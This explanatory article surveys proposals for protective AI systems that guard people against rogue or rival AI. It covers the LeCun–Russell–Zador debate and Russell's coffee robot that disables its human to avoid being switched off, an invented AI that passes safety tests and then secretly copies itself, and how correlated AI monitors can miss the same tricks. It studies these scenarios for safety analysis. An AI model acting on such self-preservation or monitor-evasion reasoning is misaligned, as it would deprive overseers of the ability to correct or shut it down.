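# Protective AI systems: using one AI to guard people against another, and whether opposed AI systems keep the peace or escalate conflict

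## The idea of a protective AI system

A protective AI system, or protector, is an AI system assigned to defend a group of people against other AI systems. People have long feared that they will one day build a machine more capable than themselves and lose control of it, or that one group of people will use such a machine against another. Some researchers have replied that AI is also the natural defence against these dangers.

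The feared opponent may be a rogue AI or a rival AI force. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against human interests and outside human control. A rival AI force is one or more AI systems able to attack under the command of another group of people. The difference matters because the people commanding a rival AI force can bargain, become frightened or retaliate, whereas nobody commands a rogue AI. In the most alarming scenarios of either kind, the opponent is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

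### A joke from 2016

The best-known version of the proposal began as a joke in an early 2016 Facebook post by Yann LeCun, who then directed the company's AI research. He enclosed the post in mock computer tags that read "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the post and answered part of it in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*.

LeCun thought an AI takeover extremely unlikely, and decades away if there was any risk at all. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. If somebody did build a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like competence across the board, he suggested that the rest of humanity could build a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". He argued that only an AGI could take over the world,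 and engineers do not know how to build one. They do already know how to build machines that beat humans in very narrow domains. A $30 toy can win at chess, and other programs can recognise obscure plant species or pick out one face among millions.

LeCun expected the narrow AI to win because it could devote all its computing resources to the fight. An evil AGI with the same resources would have to use some of them to take over the world or pursue other goals.

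Muehlhauser had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He took the tags to cover only the duel between the two machines, so he replied to the rest. He mainly objected to the word "malevolent", because he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI. The worry was about machines that do harm as a side effect of pursuing some ordinary goal, and he quoted a formulation by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. For example, a factory controller that maximises output, with no term in its objective for the river outside, will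 pollute the river as much as maximum output requires.

Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Muehlhauser did not apply the point to LeCun's narrow AI, but it applies there too. If the danger comes from well-meant objectives that leave something out, the objective of the AI built to destroy AGIs may also leave something out. In the joke, by contrast, both machines turn out as their makers intended, one evil and the other safe.

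### The debate of 2019

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece in *Scientific American*. They argued that people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce that drive by itself, any more than horns do. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, where several prominent AI researchers debated it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

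A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected first, writing that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off and try to gain power, since both help it make money. Russell then reduced the point to a toy problem using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to collect as much reward as it can. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

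Suppose the coffee is worth a reward of 1, and *p* is the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. A robot that leaves the human alone can expect a reward of 1 − *p*. A robot that presses the button first can expect 1, provided that pressing doesn't reduce its reward. Pressing is therefore the best policy whenever *p* is above zero. Staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal, which an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal, and nobody has programmed this robot with hatred or a survival instinct. Instrumental convergence, the subject of the debate, is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same few subgoals, including survival and power.

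Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who informally chaired the debate, asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five arguments. First, once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off. Second, only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. Third, only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new terms later, when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. Fourth, even a very intelligent machine can be physically attacked, much as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. Fifth, a second machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one "will win every time" if the two have similar computing resources.

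That last point repeats the 2016 joke without the tags that marked it as a joke. The stated reason had also changed. In 2016 the protector was supposed to win because its opponent had to divide its resources, and in 2019 because "specialized machines always beat general ones". These are separate claims. A general machine might postpone its conquests, put all its resources into the fight, and still lose to a specialist. Or specialists might have no inherent advantage, and an opponent that divided its resources might lose anyway.

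Zador questioned whether killing the human would be optimal for Russell's coffee robot. He argued that a robot that is less than omnipotent takes a considerable risk when it kills people, because they will retaliate. Or they might build "protector robots", whose only concern would be to stop other robots from killing humans, and which would presumably be at least as well armed as the coffee robots. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to stay switched on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing everybody would almost never be the best plan.

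His protectors add a second probability to the toy problem, *q*, which is the chance that they stop an attacking robot before it can deliver any coffee. Attacking now yields 1 − *q* and leaving the human alone yields 1 − *p*, so attacking is better for the robot only if *q* is smaller than *p*. The protectors are therefore meant to deter the robot from attacking.

Russell was not impressed. Zador, he replied, was in effect denying that 2 + 2 equals 4 on the ground that the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. In the problem as he had defined it, switching off the human *is* optimal. A robot that nobody can ever switch off, force field or no, is one of the things that people are trying to avoid. And the proposed solution was "frankly terrifying", though he supposed the NRA would approve. (The National Rifle Association is the American gun lobby, known for the view that armed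 citizens are the answer to armed criminals.)

Russell and Zador each had a point, but about largely separate questions. Russell's model shows that a machine can behave dangerously without a drive to dominate. This weakens the argument of the *Scientific American* piece, which had played down the threat of a takeover on the ground that intelligence does not bring such a drive with it. The model cannot show that killing people would be worthwhile in a world with police, armies and protector robots. Zador's reply shows how these protections could change the calculation, but it gives no reason to think that people will make *q* large enough, or that the machines they use to do so will themselves be harmless.

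LeCun was unsure whether Russell meant his comment or Zador's, but he defended the general approach. He argued that simple terms in the objective would prevent the bad behaviour. His other measures were an escalating series meant to prevent a catastrophe in the unlikely event that the safeguards failed. The protective AI is therefore a backstop in his scheme. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he accepted as true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

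Russell answered that people leave them out all the time. Social media companies had built systems to maximise clicks, which turned out to be the wrong objective. LeCun said, as reassurance, that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own case, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had been lucky to be able to reset it. This is about the only real-world evidence in the thread, and it gives some support to both sides, since the mistake happened and people corrected it. They disagreed about whether people could correct a more capable system in time, which this example does not settle.

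Bengio spelled out what might be terrifying about protector robots. He summarised LeCun and Zador as proposing defensive military robots built to kill only AIs that had gone rogue. He noted that Russell had not answered this explicitly, but inferred from Russell's sarcastic remark about the NRA an argument that people could end up worse off, because the defensive robots carry weapons by design and can be misaligned like any other robot. The rest of the debate about protectors builds on that argument. It is Bengio's interpretation of the remark, though Russell did not correct it in the exchange that followed.

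Bengio then added a worry that neither side had discussed much. Even if engineers learn to prevent rogue AIs, a single person might still unleash a dangerous AI out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power, and the AI would not have to be superintelligent. In this case the danger comes from whoever controls the AI rather than from a loss of control.

LeCun's two replies about a second machine gave it different roles. In one, he wrote that if people can build AI systems clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives, they can also build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. The second system would teach or inspect the first, not fight it. He likened it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network, the generator, produces images, for example, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, whose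 research group had introduced such networks, answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator settles on a single type of output that the discriminator happens to accept instead of learning what it should.

LeCun's other reply concerned Bengio's word "military". He wrote that defensive AI systems would be "akin to the police" and that their jurisdiction would be "strictly AI systems, not humans". This proposal is narrower and more appealing than Zador's armed guards, though designers would also have to get the limit on jurisdiction right. LeCun did not want to push the idea far. He said that until somebody had at least the hint of a design for autonomous machines with real intelligence, the debaters were arguing about the sex of angels.

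### Older relatives

Other people had proposed similar defences well before these exchanges. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) wrote mainly about nanotechnology, particularly replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves and could overrun the living world. He argued that walls would not hold against organised malice, and proposed "active shields", automated defences that would hunt dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Engineers would develop these shields by running both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories and looking for the minimum defence that reliably wins.

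Drexler based his optimism on analogies. Immune systems hold off germs, police hold off criminals, and courts check other institutions. In each case, the defenders fight on home ground, with stockpiles and allies. He concluded from such examples that "AI systems can control AI systems". He acknowledged that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can thwart it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He also declined to predict the outcome of an open-ended arms race between powers with this technology. His shields look strong largely because he assumed that whoever developed the technology first would have an overwhelming lead and use it to keep rivals from catching up, so the shields would only face what an attacker could gather in secret.

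*AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, describes a programme of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. It opens with the motto "the best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI", then mostly surveys how AI could go wrong. As a defence, it proposes building benevolent systems with empathy for humans and treating those systems decently. The programme contains no design for a machine that fights another machine, so its motto fits the idea of a protective AI system more closely than its content does.

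The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a much fuller sketch in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its preset goals would include preventing the development of technologies that threaten its work, avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and handing over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The purpose was to keep humanity safe from its own inventions while it worked out how to go through the Singularity, the expected runaway growth of machine intelligence, in a good way. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considered a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

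Goertzel did not much like his own idea. He compared it to government, which he considered offensive but made necessary by human nature. He answered the objection that nobody can specify such a machine's goals precisely by saying that one goal would be to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread the others. He admitted that it might misread that goal too. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a related objection, recorded in the reference entry *Nanny AI*, that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully benevolent superintelligence. If they are right, the nanny would provide little extra time to solve those problems, because most of them would have to be solved before it could be built.

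### Three different jobs

These proposals give the protective AI different jobs, and a system suited to one could be useless or dangerous in another.

LeCun's 2016 post is about stopping a single rogue AI. Nearly everyone wants that AI gone, no government has an obvious reason to object, and the protector's work ends once the rogue AI is gone. However, LeCun's condition that the two AIs have similar computing resources has to hold when the fight starts, and a protector that people begin to build only after the rogue AI appears may come too late. Zador's protector robots avoid this problem because they are a standing guard, already in place before the threat appears.

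Defending one population against another's AI force is much closer to ordinary military defence. The threat is Bengio's power-hungry human, perhaps backed by a state. LeCun's distinction between police and army does not hold here. If a protector disables AI systems that help run a foreign country's defences, that country's government will see this as an attack, even if the protector never touches a human being. Drexler had a similar rivalry in mind, the one between the Western democracies and the Soviet Union. He expected Soviet leaders to see a great Western breakthrough as a great threat, and thought they might attack while they still could. He proposed a shield that would protect without threatening, such as a space-based system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them, and that no general could command from day to day.

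The largest job for a protective AI is policing all other AI systems. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) explain the reason for attempting this in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. Most safety proposals are what they call local, meaning that they make one particular AI safe but do nothing about a dangerous one that somebody else builds. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth. Two of their four groups of global solutions use AI systems to restrain other AI systems. In one, the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others. In the other, many AIs develop side by side and keep each other in balance, so that together they can stop any rogue AI from taking over.

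Goertzel's nanny would be a single AI that does all the policing, and he conceded that it would need something like a world government. Either one party would install it without permission, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. Turchin and colleagues warn that the hope of taking over the world with the first AI, as one party acting alone might, gives people a motive to militarise AI. LeCun's comparison with the police also looks weaker at this scale, because ordinary police get their jurisdiction from a state and no state has jurisdiction over all the world's computers.

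In practice the jobs may be hard to separate. Drexler did not want his shields to "sit idle while dangerous weapons are amassed", and the same reasoning applies to a protector against rogue AI. It works better if it catches a rogue AI early, so it needs to watch the places where one might arise, some of which are in other countries. Its owners then start to see this modest emergency tool as a global police force, while their neighbours start to see it as a rival AI force.

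### What the proposal needs

A protective AI can do any of these jobs only if it can beat its opponent. LeCun argued briefly that it would, because the opponent has to divide its resources and because specialised machines beat general ones. Drexler argued for his shields at length, but his argument works only if the defenders have a large head start.

The protector's presence must also not provoke the war it is meant to prevent. This condition is least demanding for a system built to stop one rogue AI and most demanding for one that guards a population against its neighbours, who have to judge from outside what the system is for and what it could do to them.

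The protector must also stay loyal to the people it guards. Bengio reads Russell as requiring this, and Muehlhauser and Salamon raised the same point as an objection to the nanny AI. Loyalty matters more as the protector's job grows, because a machine powerful enough to police every AI system on Earth could do many other things with that power.

Failing one of the three conditions does less harm than failing either of the others. A protector that cannot win leaves people roughly where they were, except for the money spent and perhaps some false confidence. A protector that provokes an attack or turns on its owners leaves them worse off than if they had never built it.

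## Whether a specialised protector beats its opponent

LeCun's claim that the protector will win every time depends on three premises: the two machines have similar computing resources, the opponent has to divide its resources, and specialists beat generalists. Each premise is true only in some conflicts.

### Resources, attention and skill

Whether a protector and its opponent have equal resources depends largely on how long the opponent has had to grow. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes two ways a rogue AI might attempt a takeover. In a "blitz", it attacks during or soon after its development, perhaps because it expects its makers to shut it down and prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. Such an AI has little beyond the computers it can steal, while the defenders have nearly all the others, so the protector has far more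 resources than LeCun's condition requires. In the slower scenario, the AI works its way into the economy, conceals its aims, gains control of factories and robots, and attacks once it is strong enough. By then it may have more resources than any protector people were willing to fund in peacetime.

When the opponent is a rival AI force, which AI is stronger depends on the wealth of the people on each side. A small country has no reason to expect its protector to match a superpower's machines.

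An attacker can postpone its other projects, which removes the handicap that LeCun counted on. The protector cannot postpone its own distractions, because the attacker chooses where and when to strike, so the protector has to watch every place an attack could come from, all the time.

His evidence that specialists are powerful was that a cheap toy can win at chess. But the rules of chess limit what the opponent may do, and they don't allow unplugging the toy. Nobody can impose such rules on a rogue AI. If a protector specialises in repelling hackers, a sensible opponent will try another method, such as bribing the guards. Specialisation therefore helps where designers can list the possible attacks in advance.

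### Lanchester's square law

F. W. Lanchester, who modelled combat during the First World War, found a simple rule for weighing skill against numbers when every unit on each side can aim at the other side. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the rule in a few lines.

Suppose that *P* protector units face *A* attacking units, where a unit could be one running copy of an AI system. Each protector disables *u* attackers per hour, and each attacker disables *v* protectors per hour. The numbers then change at these rates:

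d*P*/d*t* = −*vA*

d*A*/d*t* = −*uP*

Multiplying the first equation by *uP* and the second by *vA* turns both right-hand sides into −*uvPA*. The left-hand sides are therefore always equal, so *uP*² − *vA*² stays constant during the battle. If this difference is positive at the start, the protector's numbers cannot reach zero, and the attacker loses. Each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers.

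To beat an opponent with twice as many units, a protector needs *uP*² to exceed *v*(2*P*)², so each of its units must be more than four times as effective as each attacker. In MacKay's example, units three times as effective lose to twice their number. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), if the protector's units are exactly four times as effective, the two forces dwindle together and neither wins. If they are five times as effective, the protector wins with about 45% of its units left.

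This puts a specialist that starts late at a disadvantage. If two forces begin equal and the attacker doubles its copies three times before the fight, a protector that has made no copies must be more than 64 times as effective to make up for it, because the attacker's eightfold advantage in numbers is squared. The blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, from Cold Takes, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still beat humans by outnumbering them and gathering more resources. Greater numbers would also give an attacker an advantage over a protector.

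The law supports LeCun on divided effort. If two forces are equal but the attacker has sent half of its copies away to run its factories, the remaining half has only a quarter of the protector's strength. The protector can destroy that half, destroy the other half when it returns, and still have about 71% of its own units.

A protector usually has to spread out its force as well. If it guards ten sites equally and an equal attacker puts everything into one of them, the attacker has ten times the numbers there and, under the square law, a hundred times the strength. In *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, Slavík and Švígler (2026) work out how one side should distribute its force when it knows where the other side's units are. To win at as many sites as possible, it should start with the site that needs the smallest force and work upwards. To destroy as many enemy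 units as possible under the square law, it should send each site either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the defenders, with at most one exception. In their model, neither side can move units between sites once the fighting begins. A software protector might be able to do so in seconds, which would remove much of the attacker's advantage from concentrating its force, provided that the protector notices the attack.

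The protector may not notice an attack, because attackers can hide. Deitchman's model of guerrilla warfare, which Slavík and Švígler also cover, lets one side aim while the other fires blindly into an area. Suppose the attackers hide among *S* machines, and let *u* now stand for the number of machines each protector can search and clear per hour. Most of those machines will be empty, so d*A*/d*t* becomes −*uPA*/*S*, while the attackers go on aiming as before. The protector then wins only if *uP*² is greater than 2*vSA*. With a hundred units on each side and 10,000 machines to hide in, each protector has to clear more than 200 machines in the time an attacker takes to disable one protector. A surprise attack can be nearly as damaging, because an opening blow that disables half of the protector's units cuts its strength to a quarter before it has done anything.

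MacKay describes one situation that suits an outnumbered specialist. When a small, very effective force faces a crowd too large to use all its weapons at once, the crowd's extra numbers mostly give the small force more targets. Effectiveness then matters as much as numbers, at least in the early stages.

These figures are not reliable forecasts. MacKay reports that the square law fits the records of Kursk and the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles, rather badly. Analysts have tried a looser version in which the exponent can differ from two, but the best-fitting exponent varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks the method is of little use for predicting any particular one. Hartley's analysis of many battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of about 0.7, so a protector facing twice its numbers would have to be only about 1.6 times as effective. If fights between AI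 systems resembled those battles, LeCun's specialist would be in a much better position than the square law suggests.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that Lanchester's equations describe two isolated forces without reinforcements, and that weather, misjudgement, equipment failure, intelligence and luck can all change the result. AI systems could produce reinforcements by copying themselves during a fight, and a single flaw could disable every copy of a program at once. The equations also assume that each side wants to destroy the other, but an AI that releases a pandemic does its harm without disabling any protectors.

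### How often a good defence fails

A war of attrition is the wrong model when the attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, a defence that stops 99% of them has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping a hundred in a row, and therefore about a 63% chance of failing at least once.

Three mediocre defences in layers do much better than one very good one, provided their failures are independent. If each stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts falls to about 10%.

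But the layers have to fail independently, and AI defences might not. Three AI monitors that run on the same underlying model, or learned from the same data, will probably miss some of the same things. If one attempt in a hundred uses a trick that gets past all three, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts climbs back to about 67%, slightly worse than with the single defence. An intelligent attacker will also search for such a trick instead of trying things at random. Dependence between attempts can help the defender, though, because an attacker that repeats the same failed method a hundred times has in effect made only one attempt.

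Barten and Martin recommend layers of this kind, which safety engineers compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. They also warn that the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in just one domain where victory is enough for a takeover, which they call the single domain theorem. This is nearly true by definition, but it is a useful reminder that defences in one domain, such as firewalls, do not stop attacks in another, such as a biological virus.

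They illustrate the layers with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests and then secretly spreads copies of itself. Network security systems detect strange traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and humans shut the AI down in time. Neither alarm comes from the systems that LogiCore-7 had already fooled. If the same company had built all of these systems around the same model, they could easily have failed to catch LogiCore-7 in time.

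### The offence-defence balance

When defenders buy more layers of protection, attackers can buy more attempts. The offence-defence balance measures how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. Scholars often express it as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million should overcome $2 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. They use a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attacker's expected success after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*, and examine what happens when *A* and *D* grow together.

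One of their models concerns an invasion across a border with ten points where the attacker might strike. Each unit of defenders stops two units of attackers, and the attacker can fit at most one unit at each point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. If each side has two units, the attacker strikes two points and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the attacker completely.

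Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Investment at first helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defence, but further investment lets the defender fill them. The pattern appears when a fully covered point is safe, the defender has enough resources to cover every point, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Their other main model is closer to AI. It deals with zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system contains 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10, the attacker can expect to hold 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Better search tools act like extra investment by both sides, so they should help attackers at first and defenders later.

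The turning point comes very late if the attacker needs only one flaw. By the same formula, when the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker can expect to have a usable one after finding 2. When the defender has found 90, the attacker has to find 10 on average. The attacker doesn't have to find as many flaws as the defender until the defender has found 99. The basic model also doesn't include the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

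AI could also improve these odds for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that two automated tools may be more likely than two humans to find the same flaws, and the defender can patch every flaw that both sides find. Similarity between AI systems would therefore help the defender here, although it weakens a group of monitors used together.

With missiles, by contrast, the number of hits grows even when the defender keeps pace. If every missile fired at a ship meets one interceptor that works 90% of the time, ten missiles should produce one hit and a thousand should produce a hundred. Interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to block every missile, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger salvos to keep favouring the attacker. They are unsure about drone swarms, because defending drones could coordinate, hover and take on several attackers in turn.

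A protector is therefore most likely to succeed in the long run against attacks that draw on a limited stock of weaknesses, such as the flaws in a given piece of software. The ways of deceiving a person or designing a pathogen may not be limited, or at least nobody has counted them. The models also cover only a single round of conflict and leave out the advantage of moving first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat separately.

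Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that AI is often easier to use for attack than for defence, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and cooperation than protecting everything. One person with a deepfake tool can spread a false video, while the people trying to limit the damage have to detect it, agree on what to do and act across many platforms. Corsi and colleagues add that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another.

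### Whether the protector needs its opponent's skills

The forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues against relying on a narrow protector like LeCun's. According to the post, an AI that is to hold off misaligned AI indefinitely needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. It may need more or less of each, and some additional ones. For example, police who fight armed terrorists need to be able to shoot, but also to track suspects. Computer security experts know more or less what hackers know, so each can do the other's job.

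The post gives three reasons for this symmetry. Attackers and defenders need the same understanding of the systems they are fighting over. Both have to search for weaknesses, since a defender who waits for the first successful attack may not survive it. Even a lopsided conflict includes many small, evenly matched fights, such as one between an army patrol and a band of guerrillas.

The best argument for a specialised protector is that defence sometimes takes different skills from attack. A defender has to rule out every weakness, since an attacker needs only one, but a general method can sometimes do this without examining them one by one. In formal verification, for example, programmers prove mathematically that software cannot fail in certain ways. This takes quite different skills from hacking, and a specialist could be very good at it. Vaccines and locked doors also protect people who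 know nothing about an attacker's plans. Persuasion is harder to defend against, since nobody can prove that a person cannot be fooled.

The thesis requires a defence that does not itself damage humanity's prospects and that leaves people free to go on using computers. Without this condition, a crude measure such as destroying every large data centre on Earth would count, because it would stop most rogue AIs.

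The author admits that the thesis may be too strong and that the post doesn't argue for it very well. The thesis is still plausible when the opponent can switch from one kind of attack to another. In that case, people cannot use weak AI to hold off strong AI. The protector has to be another general, highly capable system, so most of the advantage LeCun expected from specialisation disappears. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the nanny AI then applies too.

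In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) thinks that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios. His reasons include a balance between attack and defence that favours the attacker, and people's reluctance to trust a good AGI. If he is right about trust, a protector with every skill it needs could still lose because its owners would not let it use them.

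### Biology, computers and persuasion

Barten and Martin estimate the offence-defence balance separately for several domains. They call the estimates speculative, and Barten has acknowledged using AI to help write part of the analysis, so the estimates are best read as informed guesses, less useful than the reasons behind them.

Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attack. An AI could help somebody design a new pathogen quickly, while defenders have to detect it, then develop, manufacture and distribute a countermeasure. AI could speed up detection and vaccine design, and factories in many places could make the vaccines. But even a protector that excelled at biology would have to wait for production and for people to get vaccinated. They also mention vaccines that spread from person to person, though they doubt that these would be legal or acceptable. The outcome depends mainly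 on whether defenders can detect and respond to a pathogen faster than attackers can create one.

They think computer networks favour attack only moderately and that the defence has more promising tools there. AI can find and patch flaws automatically, watch for unusual activity and help to verify software. They are unsure whether verification will work on very large programs and how quickly organisations will install patches and adopt the other defences.

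Barten and Martin distinguish between persuading whole populations and persuading individuals. Attackers may have the advantage at scale because AI can produce vast amounts of propaganda, though defenders could use AI to verify claims and trace where content came from. The outcome for individuals depends on the circumstances. An AI could tailor its arguments to one person's weaknesses, but that person could have an AI adviser that points out the manipulation. Barten and Martin don't know whether such advisers would work reliably. This matters because an attacker that can persuade the right official may not need to defeat any software.

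Barten and Martin also expect a law-abiding protector to be at a disadvantage against an AI that is free to steal money and break into servers, but they say the protector might have more money, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. A comparison of computing power leaves out all of these differences.

### Building the defences first

If the balance is unfavourable, people can try to change it before the dangerous AI arrives. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed the best-known version of this idea, which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. An essay on the blog The Course Correct presents the case for d/acc, then criticises "naive defensive acceleration".

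Engineers usually make a technology safe by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but they cannot do this with a misaligned superintelligence or an engineered pandemic. They are also not good at predicting how technologies will develop. They can still speed up the technologies that help defenders, so that attacks are expensive and likely to fail by the time dangerous capabilities mature. For example, regulating every benchtop machine that makes DNA is difficult, but a would-be attacker would find it much harder to start a pandemic if everybody had ready access to vaccines and treatments. Many such defences don't need superintelligence or even AI, so they avoid much of the difficulty raised by the symmetry thesis.

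History gives some reason for optimism about this programme, because defenders adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* uses the example of accurate long-range rifles. They made it far easier to shoot at a president from a distance, but this did not have to lead to a wave of assassinations, because bodyguards could change their methods too. Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the apparent lack of a long-run trend in conflict deaths is interesting, but objects that such deaths do not measure the balance. If attack becomes easier, people may fight less out of fear, or spend far more on protection. Adaptation also requires somebody to survive the first attack and learn from it.

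The Course Correct objects instead that there is no single offence-defence balance to shift. In its hypothetical example, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory. To seize all of it, Countryland might only have to match Nationplace's spending, because Nationplace's small population would be stretched too thin. The strength of the same defences therefore depends on the attacker's objective. Similarly, a protector that reliably prevents theft from a data centre may be of little help against an opponent trying to destroy the building.

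Suppose Nationplace is so good at attacking that Countryland has to spend six dollars on defence to stop each dollar of attack, but only three dollars on attack to overcome each dollar of Nationplace's defence. Countryland is at a disadvantage in both directions, but it may prefer to attack because attacking costs it less. Better defences at home would make defence the more attractive choice only if they brought the cost of stopping a dollar of attack below three dollars.

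In one of the essay's examples, Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders. Its other neighbour, Stateground, has long had a highly contagious biological weapon but has never used it, because it feared the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive technology makes its owner easier to attack.

This case is invented, and the essay does not conclude that people should stop building defences. It describes some defensive technologies as very promising, particularly in biology, if people plan them carefully. Against a lone terrorist with a pathogen, everyone else is plainly the defender, and better vaccines are hard to object to. Two states with rival AI forces are different because either could attack first. A state facing a rogue AI could also attack first instead of waiting for the AI to act.

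## AI attackers and AI defenders in computer networks, 2016 to 2026

Computer networks are the best available test of protective AI, because AI systems already attack and defend them and people can measure the results. A tester can build a network, have an AI attack it, record how far the attack gets, then restore every machine and repeat the test.

### Two DARPA contests

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, the first large public contest between automatic hacking systems. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to run the same set of deliberately flawed programs, find the flaws, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. A machine lost points if its repairs slowed a program down or stopped it from working,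 so it couldn't protect itself by shutting everything off. People defending a hospital's network face the same limit. However, the programs ran on a small operating system that DARPA had made for the contest, so the result is weak evidence of how the machines would have performed on ordinary software.

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, the competing systems no longer attacked each other and instead worked on real code. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the teams built systems that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to find and patch flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code beforehand so they could count how many the systems missed.

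In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the competing systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the US government health research agency that worked with DARPA on the contest. DARPA gives the rates as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Both rates fit a total of 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes the second as a share of the flaws found, which would be 80%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 known flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. The systems failed to patch about a fifth of the flaws they found. A defender who ran only one of the systems should expect to do worse than all of them together.

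The systems took 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw, and each successful task cost about $152. A task could be proving that a flaw existed, patching it or assessing a report of one. DARPA compares this cost with bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The systems also found 18 genuine flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for genuine flaws, all in Java programs. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep searching, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects.

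This is encouraging for defenders under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which they eventually win by removing a limited stock of flaws. But nobody was attacking the software during the contest, so the results can't show whether defenders would have found the flaws before attackers did.

### Attacks on simulated networks

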